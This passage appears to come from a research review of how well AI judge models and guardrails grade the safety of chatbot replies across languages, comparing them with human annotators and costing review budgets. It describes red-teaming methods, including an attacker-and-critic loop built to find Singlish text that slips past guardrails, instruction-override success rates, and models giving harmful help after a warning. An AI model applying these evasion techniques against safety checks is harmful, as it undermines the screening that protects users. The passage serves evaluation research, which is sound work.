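The most common cause of disagreement was a reply that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help anyway. In one case, a user asked about running a DNA test on a named person's hair. The reply explained what the test would need and recommended legal advice. The judge accepted it because it was factual and contained a warning, while the human annotator thought the detail encouraged the user to go ahead. The judge could make the same mistake with the invented reply that turns the landlord down and then writes his advertisement anyway.

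The results come from a single run per language, and one person did all the labelling in Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu. The institutes did the work around the start of 2025, so both target models are old. The labels record acceptability, not severity, so they can't show whether a judge model can distinguish a minor failure from a serious one.

### What the judge missed in Japanese

Japan's institute published full counts for 800 replies to prompts about crime, privacy and intellectual property.

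| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 400 | 400 |
| Unacceptable according to people | 81 | 30 |
| Also unacceptable according to the judge | 41 | 11 |
| Missed by the judge | 40 (49%) | 19 (63%) |
| Disagreement on acceptability | 10.0% | 4.8% |

The judge disagreed with people about acceptability in only 59 of the 800 cases (7.4%). But those 59 were more than half of the 111 replies that people rejected. The judge never rejected a reply that people accepted, so the disagreement rate here is simply

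$$\text{disagreement} = \text{share of replies that are unacceptable} \times \text{share of those that the judge misses}$$

The judge missed a larger share of Model 2's bad replies, yet it disagreed with human graders half as often on that model because Model 2 produced fewer bad replies. A low disagreement rate may therefore mean only that the target model behaved well in that language. More frequent bad replies could also explain part of the high disagreement rate for Japanese. Attempts to override one model's instructions succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English, so the judge had more bad replies to miss in Japanese.

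The judge raised no false alarms, which is why Japan's institute considers it promising as a screening tool. But missed failures matter more in screening, because nobody reads a reply that the screen has passed. A team could trust this judge's 52 rejections without checking them, but would have to read the other 748 replies to find the 59 failures the judge missed.

The annotators could also see the judge's verdict and which model had written the reply. Some may have gone along with the judge when they were unsure, which would make the judge look more accurate than it was. This may even explain why no annotator overruled a rejection. The institute recommends hiding the verdict and the model's identity in future.

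### Severity grades and chance agreement

*MHSafeEval* (2026), which grades severity, reports agreement of 78% to 87% but a kappa of only 0.33 to 0.39. This can happen when one grade is much more common than the others, because graders then often agree by chance. Suppose two graders each call 20 of 100 replies severe and the other 80 mild, but agree on only 10 of the severe ones. Each grader then calls mild half of the replies that the other calls severe. They still agree on 80% of all replies, but chance alone would give 68%, so kappa is only about 0.38.

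If *MHSafeEval* used ordinary unweighted kappa, its published ranges imply that the agreement expected by chance was between 64% and 81%. Much of the raw agreement is therefore due to the uneven distribution of grades.

A low kappa can mislead too. Suppose a judge model catches 90% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. If half the replies are harmful, its kappa against a perfect grader is 0.85. If only 2% are harmful, its kappa is about 0.40. A judge could therefore seem worse in one language than another just because the target model produced harmful replies less often in that language. The counts behind the percentages, like those from Japan, avoid both problems by showing how many harmful replies the judge missed and how many harmless ones it flagged.

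### The same reply in six languages

Judges can also be tested without human labels by checking whether they give the same verdict when only the language changes. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) tested six judge models this way. GPT-4o mini first answered 56 queries about violence and other obvious dangers, and 300 queries that asked for advice in regulated fields such as finance, or for automated decisions about people. Google Translate then translated the queries and answers into French, Arabic, Farsi, Telugu and Hindi. Each judge answered the same six yes-or-no questions about every version.

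The table shows how consistently each judge graded the queries about violence across the six languages. The measure is Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement as kappa does but can handle more than two sets of labels.

| Judge | Did the model refuse? | Is the reply safe? | Is it culturally sensitive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
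| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| Command A | 0.91 | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.02 |

All six judges recognised refusals consistently. Only Llama 3.3 did well on cultural sensitivity, and Gemma 3 was barely more consistent than chance. Cultural sensitivity is probably harder to judge partly because it isn't obvious what it means for a reply that declines to help with a crime, whereas a refusal usually contains words that are still recognisable after translation. The translation may also have removed some cultural cues.

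Judges' raw self-agreement on refusals was almost perfect for the advice queries, but this is weak evidence of reliability because GPT-4o mini hardly ever refused these queries and nearly every label was "no". Claude Haiku 4.5 matched its own labels 99.4% of the time but had an alpha of only 0.16.

The judges also disagreed with one another. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of the English advice unsafe, on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice in regulated fields, while the other judges accepted much more of it. They had all read the same English text, so language can't explain the disagreement. The judges had to decide whether each reply was safe, but their instructions didn't specify whether financial advice from a chatbot could count as safe.

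A change of dialect is smaller than a change of language, but it can also affect a judge. Faisal and colleagues (2025), cited by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, found that judge models were inconsistent across dialects when identifying toxic text. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also tested the effect of style by having GPT-4o mini rewrite each piece of advice in ten ways, for example more formally, more briefly or with the conclusion first. The judges' safety labels usually stayed the same, but agreement was much lower after correction for chance. If formality can affect a judge's label, a judge could well label an advertisement in Singlish differently from one in standard English.

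As with agreement under a shared rubric, consistency doesn't make a judge right.

### Finding cultural errors

*JuICE* (2026) directly compares judge models with local readers, but on cultural and linguistic errors rather than harms. In one example, a story set in Indonesia uses the scent of jasmine to suggest peace, but Indonesian readers associate the scent with funerals and spirits. A judge model that misses this error might also miss what a condition about cooking suggests to a tenant.

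Three language models wrote 1,050 stories, lists of ideas and pieces of advice for the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh, in English and in each country's main language. Two native speakers and two judge models marked the errors in each text. The final collection contains the 7,470 errors that were confirmed by every person who checked them. Several newer judge models were then tested on finding these errors.

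| Judge | Marked passages that were confirmed errors | Confirmed errors found | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46% | 55% | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.5 | 48% | 52% | 0.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55% | 36% | 0.44 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 59% | 34% | 0.43 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 40% | 23% | 0.29 |

The judges were better at finding language mistakes and wrong facts than errors of association or fit. They were worst at noticing when a text left out something that local readers would consider essential. The six best judges found only 19% to 31% of these omissions. In a simpler task, deciding whether a given sentence contained an error, Claude Opus 4.7 found only 24% of the faulty sentences, but it was still right 85% of the time because most sentences had no errors.

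These results don't show that people would do better alone, since the human annotators found about 2.3 errors per text and the finished collection contains about 7.1. Even if each of the two readers averaged 2.3 and they never found the same error, the models must have supplied many errors that both readers missed and later confirmed. People may find it easier to agree with a proposed error than to notice it themselves, so some of these confirmations could be too generous. But a model judge that suggests errors to a local reader seems more useful than either working alone.

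Errors that need some interpretation, such as a wrong association or tone, made up 46.5% of the errors that people found, compared with 39.1% for Gemini and 24.0% for GPT. Some of the later judges' "false alarms" may have been real errors, because the strict inclusion rule dropped anything that one reader saw and another didn't.

Giving Gemma 4 31B definitions and examples of each kind of error made it a slightly better judge. It found 39% of the confirmed errors instead of 34%, but a larger share of the passages it marked were false alarms, so its F1 rose only from 0.43 to 0.44. Instructions can remind a model to consider associations, but they provide local knowledge, such as what jasmine means in Java, only if someone includes it.

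### A judge that held up in Chinese and Hindi

The most favourable evidence for machine graders comes from Nawal and colleagues, who had GPT-4o score replies to harmful requests on a scale of 1 to 5. One native speaker each of English, Chinese and Hindi then scored 400 replies with the same rubric, without knowing which model had written them or under what conditions.

| Language | Same score | Weighted kappa |
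|---|---|---|
| English | 85% | 0.72 |
| Chinese | 81% | 0.75 |
| Hindi | 78% | 0.73 |

Exact agreement was lower in Hindi than in English, but weighted kappa, which penalises large differences more than small ones, was about the same. Perhaps the differences in Hindi were mostly small, or the scores were spread more evenly over the scale. Either way, the judge was apparently not much worse in Chinese or Hindi than in English. The annotators worked more independently than those in the joint test, so these results are stronger evidence about the judge than that test's results.

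Because each language had only one annotator, we can't separate the difficulty of Hindi from the habits of the person who graded it. We also have no figure for agreement between two people, so we can't tell whether 0.73 is close to the best any grader could achieve.

The scale measures compliance more than severity. A 1 means the model declined or steered the user towards something safe, and a 5 means it did everything the user asked. Complete help with a petty fraud would therefore get a 5, while partial help with a violent attack might get a 4.

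Newer judges supported one of the study's main comparisons. Nawal and colleagues had four models answer the same requests under two instructions, one requiring English and the other requiring the language of a translated web page. According to GPT-4o, harmful replies rose from 50.3% to 57.4% when the models couldn't use English. GPT-5.5 put the rise at 48.7% to 54.1%. The two judges disagreed about some individual replies but would have led a developer to the same conclusion. (Their kappa on these replies was 0.87.)

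The evidence is weaker for languages with less text online. No native speaker checked the judge in Igbo, Swahili, Lao or Haitian Creole. Instead, Nawal and colleagues translated some of the replies into English and had GPT-4o grade them again. In one sample of 163 Igbo replies, the share labelled harmful rose from 46.6% to 57.1% after translation, with 31 verdicts changing from safe to harmful and 14 from harmful to safe. Swahili replies to translated requests showed a similar but smaller shift.

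GPT-4o may overlook harm in Igbo that it would recognise in English, but the translation program may also have turned broken Igbo into fluent English and made useless replies look usable. In a second check, Gemini 3.1 Pro read replies in the original languages and labelled fewer of them harmful than GPT-4o had in each of the four languages. The two judges agreed on only 73% of the Lao replies (a kappa of 0.49). The first check therefore suggests that GPT-4o is too lenient in Igbo, while the second suggests that it is too strict. A few hundred verdicts from Igbo speakers would help show which is right.

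### Language, context or rubric

A judge model can misgrade a reply because it misreads the language, lacks a local fact, or has instructions that don't cover the case. The joint test has examples of all three causes, and each needs a different remedy.

Some of the judge's mistakes clearly came from language. In Farsi, it missed refusals unless they came at the start of the reply. Models writing in Farsi often explained first and declined later, perhaps because a blunt refusal is impolite. In Swahili, the judge recorded no refusal in a reply that began "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't"). A better multilingual judge, or a few examples of how people decline in each language, might fix such errors. Translating the reply first might also help, but could lose local hints.

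In other cases the judge lacked context. The Cantonese annotator found that it ignored the region the reply was meant for, failed to account for some personal information being deliberately public, and was too confident about whether an unfamiliar poem was real or made up. The judge would need the user's location, the local law and perhaps a way to look up poems, none of which translation would provide.

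The judge's most common error was accepting harmful help that follows a warning. This looks like a rubric problem because it also occurred in English, where it was common in the disagreements over privacy. In the Telugu test, one model replied entirely in English with a procedure for making a deceptive advertisement, and the judge accepted the reply because it ended with a short passage on ethics.

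The instructions for human annotators had the same weakness. The Cantonese annotator reported that, under the guidelines, a reply with usable details for making a fake video of a public figure was acceptable if it included a warning. A reply about tracing digital art gave no harmful steps but was unacceptable because it lacked a warning. The annotator applied both rules but questioned the first. Some of the judge's apparent errors may therefore have been correct applications of a bad rule. A better rule would tell graders to ignore warnings and assess what the user could do with the rest of the reply.

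A few cases can't be clearly attributed to one cause. The judge gave different verdicts on two similar stories about a man who defends his town with illegal ammunition. The man had a Western name in the English story and an Afghan name in the Farsi one. The judge may have reacted to the language, the name or some other difference between the stories. Swapping the names and grading both stories again would help separate these explanations.

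A team could sort its own disagreements in much the same way, by having the judge regrade each disputed reply once in a careful human translation, once with a note on the relevant local facts, and once under a clearer rule. Whichever change makes the judge's grade match the human grade suggests the cause. The team should also regrade replies on which the judge and people already agreed in the same ways, because a note saying that landlords use cooking conditions to exclude tenants might make the judge flag every advertisement that mentions a kitchen.

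If none of the changes moves the judge, the disagreement may be about values, or the human label may be wrong.

### How good the human standard is

All these comparisons treat human labels as correct, but the human reviewers in the joint test were not very consistent either. The four people who reviewed the Korean replies often disagreed, and reviewers sometimes changed their own verdicts on a second reading. In some of these cases, the judge's output had helped them reconsider. Korea's institute recommends replacing the yes-or-no label with several grades, which would record borderline cases better but also give reviewers more ways to disagree.

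Annotators for different languages can also apply different standards. When the models gave similar replies in English and French to a question about disabling copyright protection, the French annotator thought the details were specific enough to act on, but the English annotator didn't. Vij and colleagues attribute more than 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in the replies. The rest may come from the annotators.

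A judge model's agreement with people should therefore be compared with people's agreement with one another. When people sorted a sample of the errors in *JuICE* into categories, their kappa with one another was 0.59. The model that sorted the rest had a kappa of 0.56 with people. That is only moderate agreement, but a second person would have agreed only slightly more. A judge with a kappa of 0.56 would be a poor substitute for people on a task where they reach 0.9 with one another.

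Human graders may also tire. One person read all 496 Farsi replies, and each of the three annotators in the study by Nawal and colleagues read 400. At two minutes per reply, 400 replies take more than 13 hours, and much of the material is unpleasant. A team can test for fatigue by showing graders some replies both early and late and counting how often the verdict changes. A judge model doesn't get tired, but it can be just as inconsistent when the wording of a reply changes.

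Graders have limited attention, even in a short session. In *JuICE*, 69.7% of the errors people found in American English required interpretation, compared with only 36.1% in Bengali, where most were straightforward language mistakes. The researchers suggest that obvious mistakes may have distracted readers from subtler ones. If so, graders might mark down a clumsy Singlish reply for its grammar but miss its exclusionary content. Grading language and harm in separate passes might help.

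The people who supply the labels are also a narrow group. *JuICE* recruited 44 native speakers, mostly through universities and an online work platform, and warns that younger and better-educated readers may notice different errors from other people. Nawal and colleagues used graduate students. Canada's institute says future tests in Farsi should take account of Dari and Tajik speakers, whose judgements might differ from those of its one evaluator.

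In STAR, their 2024 study of human red teaming, Weidinger and colleagues tried to address both rater disagreement and narrow panels. They arranged for members of the group targeted in a dialogue to rate it. When two raters disagreed, a third person read their ratings and reasons before giving a verdict. They wanted to use the disagreement as information, which a majority vote or an average would have hidden.

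This suits a harm that most people overlook. If a homeowner finds the rental advertisement acceptable but a rejected tenant explains that the cooking condition excludes her ethnic group, a third reader who had never noticed such conditions can then recognise one.

Matching by group has limits, since people from the same group also disagree. The third reader may also side with the rater who writes more persuasively. That risk could grow if one of the two raters is a judge model, which can produce a fluent reason for any verdict. It would therefore be safer to show the third reader the reasons without saying who wrote them, and to keep all three verdicts on record.

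## Dividing the work between people and machines

A team with a few native speakers has to decide how to use their time. The speakers could write requests, discard machine-written ones that sound wrong, label replies, or settle disagreements between other graders. RabakBench, the safety test for Singapore, is a useful example because it used people for a small part of almost every task and reports many of the numbers.

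### How people and models built RabakBench

In *Lost in Localization*, Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025) started with harmful and harmless Singlish comments from local web forums. People write such comments to each other, not to a chatbot, so the team used templates to turn some into requests.

To get harder cases, the team set up a loop in which an attacking model wrote Singlish text and sent it to a guardrail, and a second model, the critic, read the guardrail's verdict and suggested what to try next. The loop looked for both harmful text that the guardrail passed and harmless text that it blocked. A human reviewer then discarded anything that made no sense or didn't fit local usage. This loop supplied 293 of the final 1,341 examples (21.8%).

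Three models labelled each text yes or no for six categories of harm (hate, insults, sexual content, physical violence, self-harm and other misconduct), and the majority vote determined the label. GPT-4o mini then translated everything into Chinese, Malay and Tamil, which gave 5,364 examples in four language varieties. The translations kept the labels of the Singlish originals.

Language professionals in Singapore prepared 20 example translations per language to guide the rest of the translation. For each sentence, they could choose among three machine translations or write their own, and they narrowed the options down over three rounds. Nine of the 20 final versions in Chinese and nine in Tamil were machine translations, but only two in Malay were. The Malay group often replaced standard spellings with colloquial ones to keep the tone of the Singlish.

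### What the 50 expert-labelled examples show

To choose the three labelling models, the team had six trained experts, all fluent in Singlish, label 50 examples. Six candidate models labelled the same texts. The team then used a method called the Alt-Test, which leaves out one expert at a time and checks whether the model's labels are at least as close to the other five experts' labels as the absent expert's were. A model's score is the average over the experts:

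$$\rho = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{j=1}^{6}\frac{\text{examples on which the model does at least as well as expert } j}{\text{examples labelled by expert } j}$$

Gemini 2.0 Flash, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku did best. Their kappas with the experts' consensus were 0.72, 0.69 and 0.68.

This is good evidence that people don't have to label every example. Six experts read 50 texts each, or 300 readings in total, whereas the same panel would have needed 8,046 to label all 1,341 Singlish texts. The three models were also small or cheap, and newer models have long since overtaken them. But the three models' instructions explained about 60 Singlish expressions and listed the traits that Singapore's constitution and employment guidelines protect, so the models didn't have to know these things already.

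The test is weaker evidence about difficult cases. Ties count in the model's favour, so a model gets full credit for every easy text on which everyone agrees. If 40 of the 50 texts were that easy and the model did worse than every expert on the other ten, it would still score 0.8. The sample could also have missed some kinds of harm entirely. If a harm makes up 3% of the collection, or about 40 texts, a random sample of 50 has a 22% chance of containing no examples of it.

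The labels also cover only what users write, not a chatbot's replies, so the experiment can't show whether the same models would detect that a rental advertisement excludes someone.

### The severity levels

Four of the six categories have two severity levels. Chua and colleagues report no separate check of whether models and people agree on these levels, so the kappas of about 0.7 give no reason to trust the severity grades.

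The labelling instructions show why a check would be useful. Chua and colleagues say local readers understand a Singlish phrase about jumping onto the train tracks as ordinary frustration, while most guardrails treat it as a serious risk of self-harm. But the instructions for the labelling models use nearly the same phrase as an example of suicidal thoughts, at the lower level. A model that followed the instructions would therefore label a common exaggeration as self-harm.

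The levels also contain value judgements, as any rubric does. In the category for other misconduct, the higher level is for illegal conduct. In the instructions' examples, a plan to bully someone online until they leave school is graded lower than a request to buy illegal pills. Sexuality isn't on the list of protected traits, so abuse aimed at gay people counts as an insult and gets no severity level, which gay Singaporeans might reasonably object to.

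### Thirteen guardrails

Chua and colleagues ran 13 guardrails on the finished collection. The table gives F1 scores out of 100 for six of them.

| Guardrail | Singlish | Chinese | Malay | Tamil | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 79.0 | 82.5 | 84.3 | 83.3 | 82.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 81.7 | 86.6 | 81.6 | 76.7 | 81.7 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 60.5 | 54.2 | 65.9 | 73.8 | 63.6 |
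| WildGuard 7B | 78.9 | 68.8 | 39.0 | 2.3 | 47.3 |
| Perspective API | 37.8 | 50.5 | 24.3 | 1.0 | 28.4 |
| AWS Bedrock Guardrail | 66.5 | 0.6 | 18.5 | 0.6 | 21.5 |

The other seven averaged between 31.7 and 69.5. Because the texts are parallel, these differences between languages are easier to interpret than they would be if the content also varied. WildGuard and the AWS product evidently can't screen Tamil, regardless of how they perform in Singlish.

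About 77% of the examples are unsafe, so a program that flagged every text would have 77% precision and 100% recall, for an F1 of about 87%. This is higher than the average F1 of any guardrail tested. A high F1 on this collection therefore doesn't show that a guardrail rarely flags harmless Singlish. Wrongful flagging was one of the problems the team wanted to measure, and the false alarm rate on the harmless texts would measure it directly.

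The attack loop had also targeted four of the 13 guardrails and kept texts that they misclassified. This may have lowered their scores somewhat compared with the other nine.

Poor translation could explain part of the Tamil results. When people rated 200 of the machine translations from 1 to 5, the Tamil ones averaged 2.49, while the 20 professional ones averaged 3.30. In Chinese and Malay, the machine translations were about as good as the professional ones. The raters found a problem that didn't show up in an automatic measure of similarity to the Singlish, where machine and professional Tamil scored nearly the same (29.5 and 30.8). However, only two of the raters read Tamil, and they may have been strict.

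### Human prompts as seeds

RabakBench mostly uses people to check and guide what machines produce. Seed2Harvest, a method from *Bridging the Scale Gap* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2026), starts with people's work and uses machines to expand it. The team analysed 3,748 prompts that people had written to get harmful pictures out of image generators, and identified the strategies behind them. A program then used these strategies to turn human-written prompts into many variants.

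The variants were about as effective as the human prompts and increased coverage of places and demographic groups about 20-fold. This supports using machines to produce many prompts once people have supplied the idea, but it is weaker evidence that the machine found 20 times as many local harms. If coverage counts the places and groups that appear in the prompts, a program can raise it by replacing one country with another, even though a stereotype about one group may mean nothing when applied to another. A local resident would have to check which variants still make sense.

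The experiment also tested image models. A picture can show a stereotype that the prompt never mentions, so strategies that work on image generators may not work on a chatbot asked to write an advertisement.

### When a machine makes suggestions

People and machines can share every step of red teaming instead of working in sequence. Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, tested this with 71 students at an American university, most of whom had never done red teaming. The students looked for failures in a chatbot that recommends products, spending 12 minutes alone and 12 minutes with three automated assistants. One assistant suggested messages to send, another pointed out possible failures in the replies, and the third drafted the report. About half the students used the assistants first.

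With help, the students' average success rate rose from 4.0% to 14.2%. The increase may partly reflect a change in judgement, because the students decided what counted as a success, and in the assisted condition they had seen a machine's assessment first. Park and colleagues suggest having experts judge the conversations without knowing which condition they came from.

With the assistant's suggestions, each student tried 3.3 kinds of attack on average instead of 2.5. But the group as a whole had already tried every kind on the researchers' list without help, so the assistant spread known ideas to more people. The suggestions also influenced what students wrote themselves. Six students described being steered by them, and one said, "I started to write my own prompts that followed a similar style." This influence isn't always bad, since the messages students wrote themselves succeeded more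 often in the assisted condition than without help (12.9% against 4.4%).

The imitation could cause testers to miss local harms, though. A team recruits a Singaporean tester because she may think of something nobody else has listed. If she first sees ten suggestions about slurs, she may write an eleventh and never get to the condition about cooking. The study can't show how often this happens, because it sorted failures into eight fixed types and didn't examine dialect. A sensible precaution is to have testers write their own requests before they see the machine's suggestions.

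The assistants had a stronger effect on the written record. Of 160 drafted reports, the students submitted 150 without changing a word. The second assistant flagged 275 of 310 replies as failures, and on 222 of these (81%) the student's severity rating matched the assistant's. Yet the students counted only 51 attacks as successful, so they must have disagreed with the assistant about many replies, or at least not considered them successes, while leaving its severity rating in place.

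The students rated 43% of the assisted exchanges high or critical, compared with 14% of the unassisted ones. The assisted students may have found much worse failures, but they may also have accepted the machine's grades because changing them took effort. To get an independent human grade, a team has to ask for it before showing the machine's.

Park and colleagues also interviewed four practitioners who evaluate AI systems in online commerce. One said, "Our jobs are to manage the red teaming agents." The practitioners wanted to know how recent the assistant's attacks were and whether its suggestions were becoming repetitive. They also wanted to replay successful attacks after a fix, which requires a record of what the assistant proposed and what the person changed.

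### What practitioners and laboratories report

Other practitioners have been slower to hand work over to machines. *Organization Matters* draws mainly on interviews with 15 red teamers in China. Eleven of them had high hopes for automated tools but didn't rely on the ones available, complaining that they were inaccurate or didn't fit their needs. One, though, used ChatGPT to rewrite a single good example of misinformation into many variants, which is roughly what Seed2Harvest does. The study appeared in 2025, so the complaints are about tools that are now old.

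Its interviews also show that human testers don't always use their judgement. One red teamer at a social media company worked from a fixed list of keywords, and his team's discussions didn't go beyond it. Another tester, an outside expert on a government chatbot, received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and tried to make the chatbot repeat them. A program could do both jobs, and a local person who only checks a list adds little to what it already contains.

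The dataset makers interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* rely on automatic grading largely because of scale. One had run a competition that produced more than 2 million chats, far too many for people to read. But some interviewees also said machines couldn't reliably make certain judgments, such as whether instructions for making a poison would work.

In November 2024, OpenAI described using manual, automated and mixed methods for red teaming. Its staff set the first priorities, and outside testers refined or expanded them. OpenAI chose these testers partly for their languages and knowledge of regional politics, and turned their findings into automated tests for later models. It did not say how many testers or hours it used for any language. The description is also almost two years old, so it is weak evidence of how OpenAI or any other laboratory tests models in different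 languages today.

OpenAI expected that people would need more knowledge to judge models' outputs as the models improved. This is plausible for chemistry, but a tenant who knows what a rental condition about cooking means doesn't need to learn more when the model improves.

### How to spend 40 hours

Suppose a team has 10,000 machine-made variants of requests in Singlish, one reply to each, and 40 hours from native reviewers. At two minutes per reply, the reviewers can read 1,200 replies, or 12%. A judge model has already labelled all 10,000 replies. In tests on standard English, it caught 90% of harmful replies and wrongly flagged 5% of harmless ones.

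In Singlish, unknown to the team, the judge catches only 70%. If 600 of the replies are truly harmful, these are its verdicts:

| | Judge says harmful | Judge says safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 420 | 180 | 600 |
| Harmless | 470 | 8,930 | 9,400 |
| Total | 890 | 9,110 | 10,000 |

Reviewing only the flagged replies would undercount the harmful ones. Reviewers would take just under 30 hours to read all 890, and they would confirm 420 as harmful and clear 470. If the team then divided 420 by 0.9 to correct for the judge's known error rate, it would estimate about 467 harmful replies. The true number is 600, and the team could not detect the error from the flagged replies alone.

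In the remaining ten hours or so, the reviewers can read 310 replies chosen at random from those the judge marked safe. On average, about six will be harmful. If the judge caught 90% of harmful replies, the reviewers should find only one or two, and the chance of finding six or more would be about 0.6%. So this small sample is enough to show that the judge's error rate in English doesn't hold in Singlish.

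The sample also gives a better estimate of the total:

$$\hat{H} = H_{\text{flagged}} + N_{\text{safe}}\cdot\frac{m}{n}$$

Here *H*flagged is the number of flagged replies that reviewers confirm as harmful, *N*safe is the number of replies that the judge called safe, and *m* is the number of harmful replies among the *n* of those that reviewers read. With the numbers above, the estimate is 420 + 9,110 × 6/310, or about 596. It is imprecise because reviewers found only six harmful replies in the sample, and the 95% range for the harmful replies that the judge missed runs from roughly 65 to 380.

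A team that cares more about the estimate could read a random half of the flagged replies and use the remaining time to read 755 of the "safe" ones. This narrows the range to roughly 100 to 300, but the team would confirm only about 210 failures to repair instead of 420. The estimate may matter more before a release, while the confirmed failures probably matter more once the team has decided to retrain the model.

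The six missed replies can also help improve the judge's instructions. If four of them exclude tenants through a condition about cooking, the team can explain such conditions in the instructions and have the judge regrade all 9,110 "safe" replies with little extra work. The reviewers would then need to check a fresh sample for false alarms.

The sample has to be random, or at least drawn with known probabilities. Reviewers who pick out replies that look suspicious will find more harm, but the team can't use their findings to estimate how common harm is overall. One compromise is to sample more heavily where two judge models disagree and weight the results to correct for it. In the comparison by Wan and colleagues, evaluators disagreed on most of the harmful replies. Reviewers still have to read some replies that every judge labels safe, because any local harm that all the judges miss will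 be among them.

The sample should also cover many different requests, because replies to variants of one request tend to fail together. Reviewers should see flagged and "safe" replies in mixed order, with the judge's verdicts hidden.

The budget assumes one reader per reply and a yes-or-no answer. Severity grades take longer, and the team can't tell whether a low grade reflects the reply or the reader unless a second person grades some of the same replies. Having a second person grade 100 replies would add three hours and 20 minutes.

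### Pay, scarcity and exposure

At a hypothetical wage of $30 an hour, 40 hours of review would cost $1,200. Reading all 10,000 replies would take 333 hours and cost about $10,000. A large developer could easily afford that for one dialect, but a hundred dialects would cost about $1 million a round, and the team would have to pay again for each new model.

Finding the readers may be harder than paying them. One of the dataset makers called human evaluators "really hard to recruit", even though he wasn't looking for speakers of a particular dialect. Even in Singapore, where Malay and Tamil are official languages, Chua and colleagues had only two people rate the translations in each, compared with five for Chinese. Two readers would each need about four weeks of full-time work to get through 333 hours of replies. With so few people, one reader's habits can change the result, as Chua and colleagues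 acknowledge for their own ratings.

How a team pays its testers and reviewers can affect their work. Testers who earn a bonus for each failure they find have a reason to flag doubtful replies, and reviewers who earn a fixed sum per reply have a reason to hurry. An hourly wage avoids both problems. Some projects rely on volunteers or interns, which saves money but limits the work to people who can afford to do it.

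The work can also harm the people who do it. Most of the companies described in *Organization Matters* offered no formal psychological support, and one tester said that he and his colleagues had to look after their own mental health. Another said that managers gradually moved the checking of machine-generated pornography from men to women, partly because they thought it was harming the men. That is one person's account of one company, but the study also found red teams made up of junior staff, including one of four part-time interns, and such workers are in a poor position to refuse this work.

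Automation can reduce this exposure, but less than one might expect, because people have to label harmful text before a classifier can learn to recognise it. If a judge model removes most of the harmless replies, people also see a higher proportion of harmful ones. In the invented budget, 6% of all replies are harmful, compared with 47% of flagged replies. Adding the random sample of "safe" replies lowers the harmful share to about 36%, which is a small additional reason to include it.

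Local review makes the problem more personal. The best judge of an advertisement that excludes an ethnic group may be someone from that group, and she would spend her 40 hours reading insults and exclusions aimed at people like her. Chua and colleagues let annotators opt out of sensitive tasks. A team could also limit the hours per day, rotate the subjects, and have her grade a sample of each kind of failure instead of hundreds of variants. The team learns very little from the twentieth respelling of an insult, and it is still unpleasant to read.
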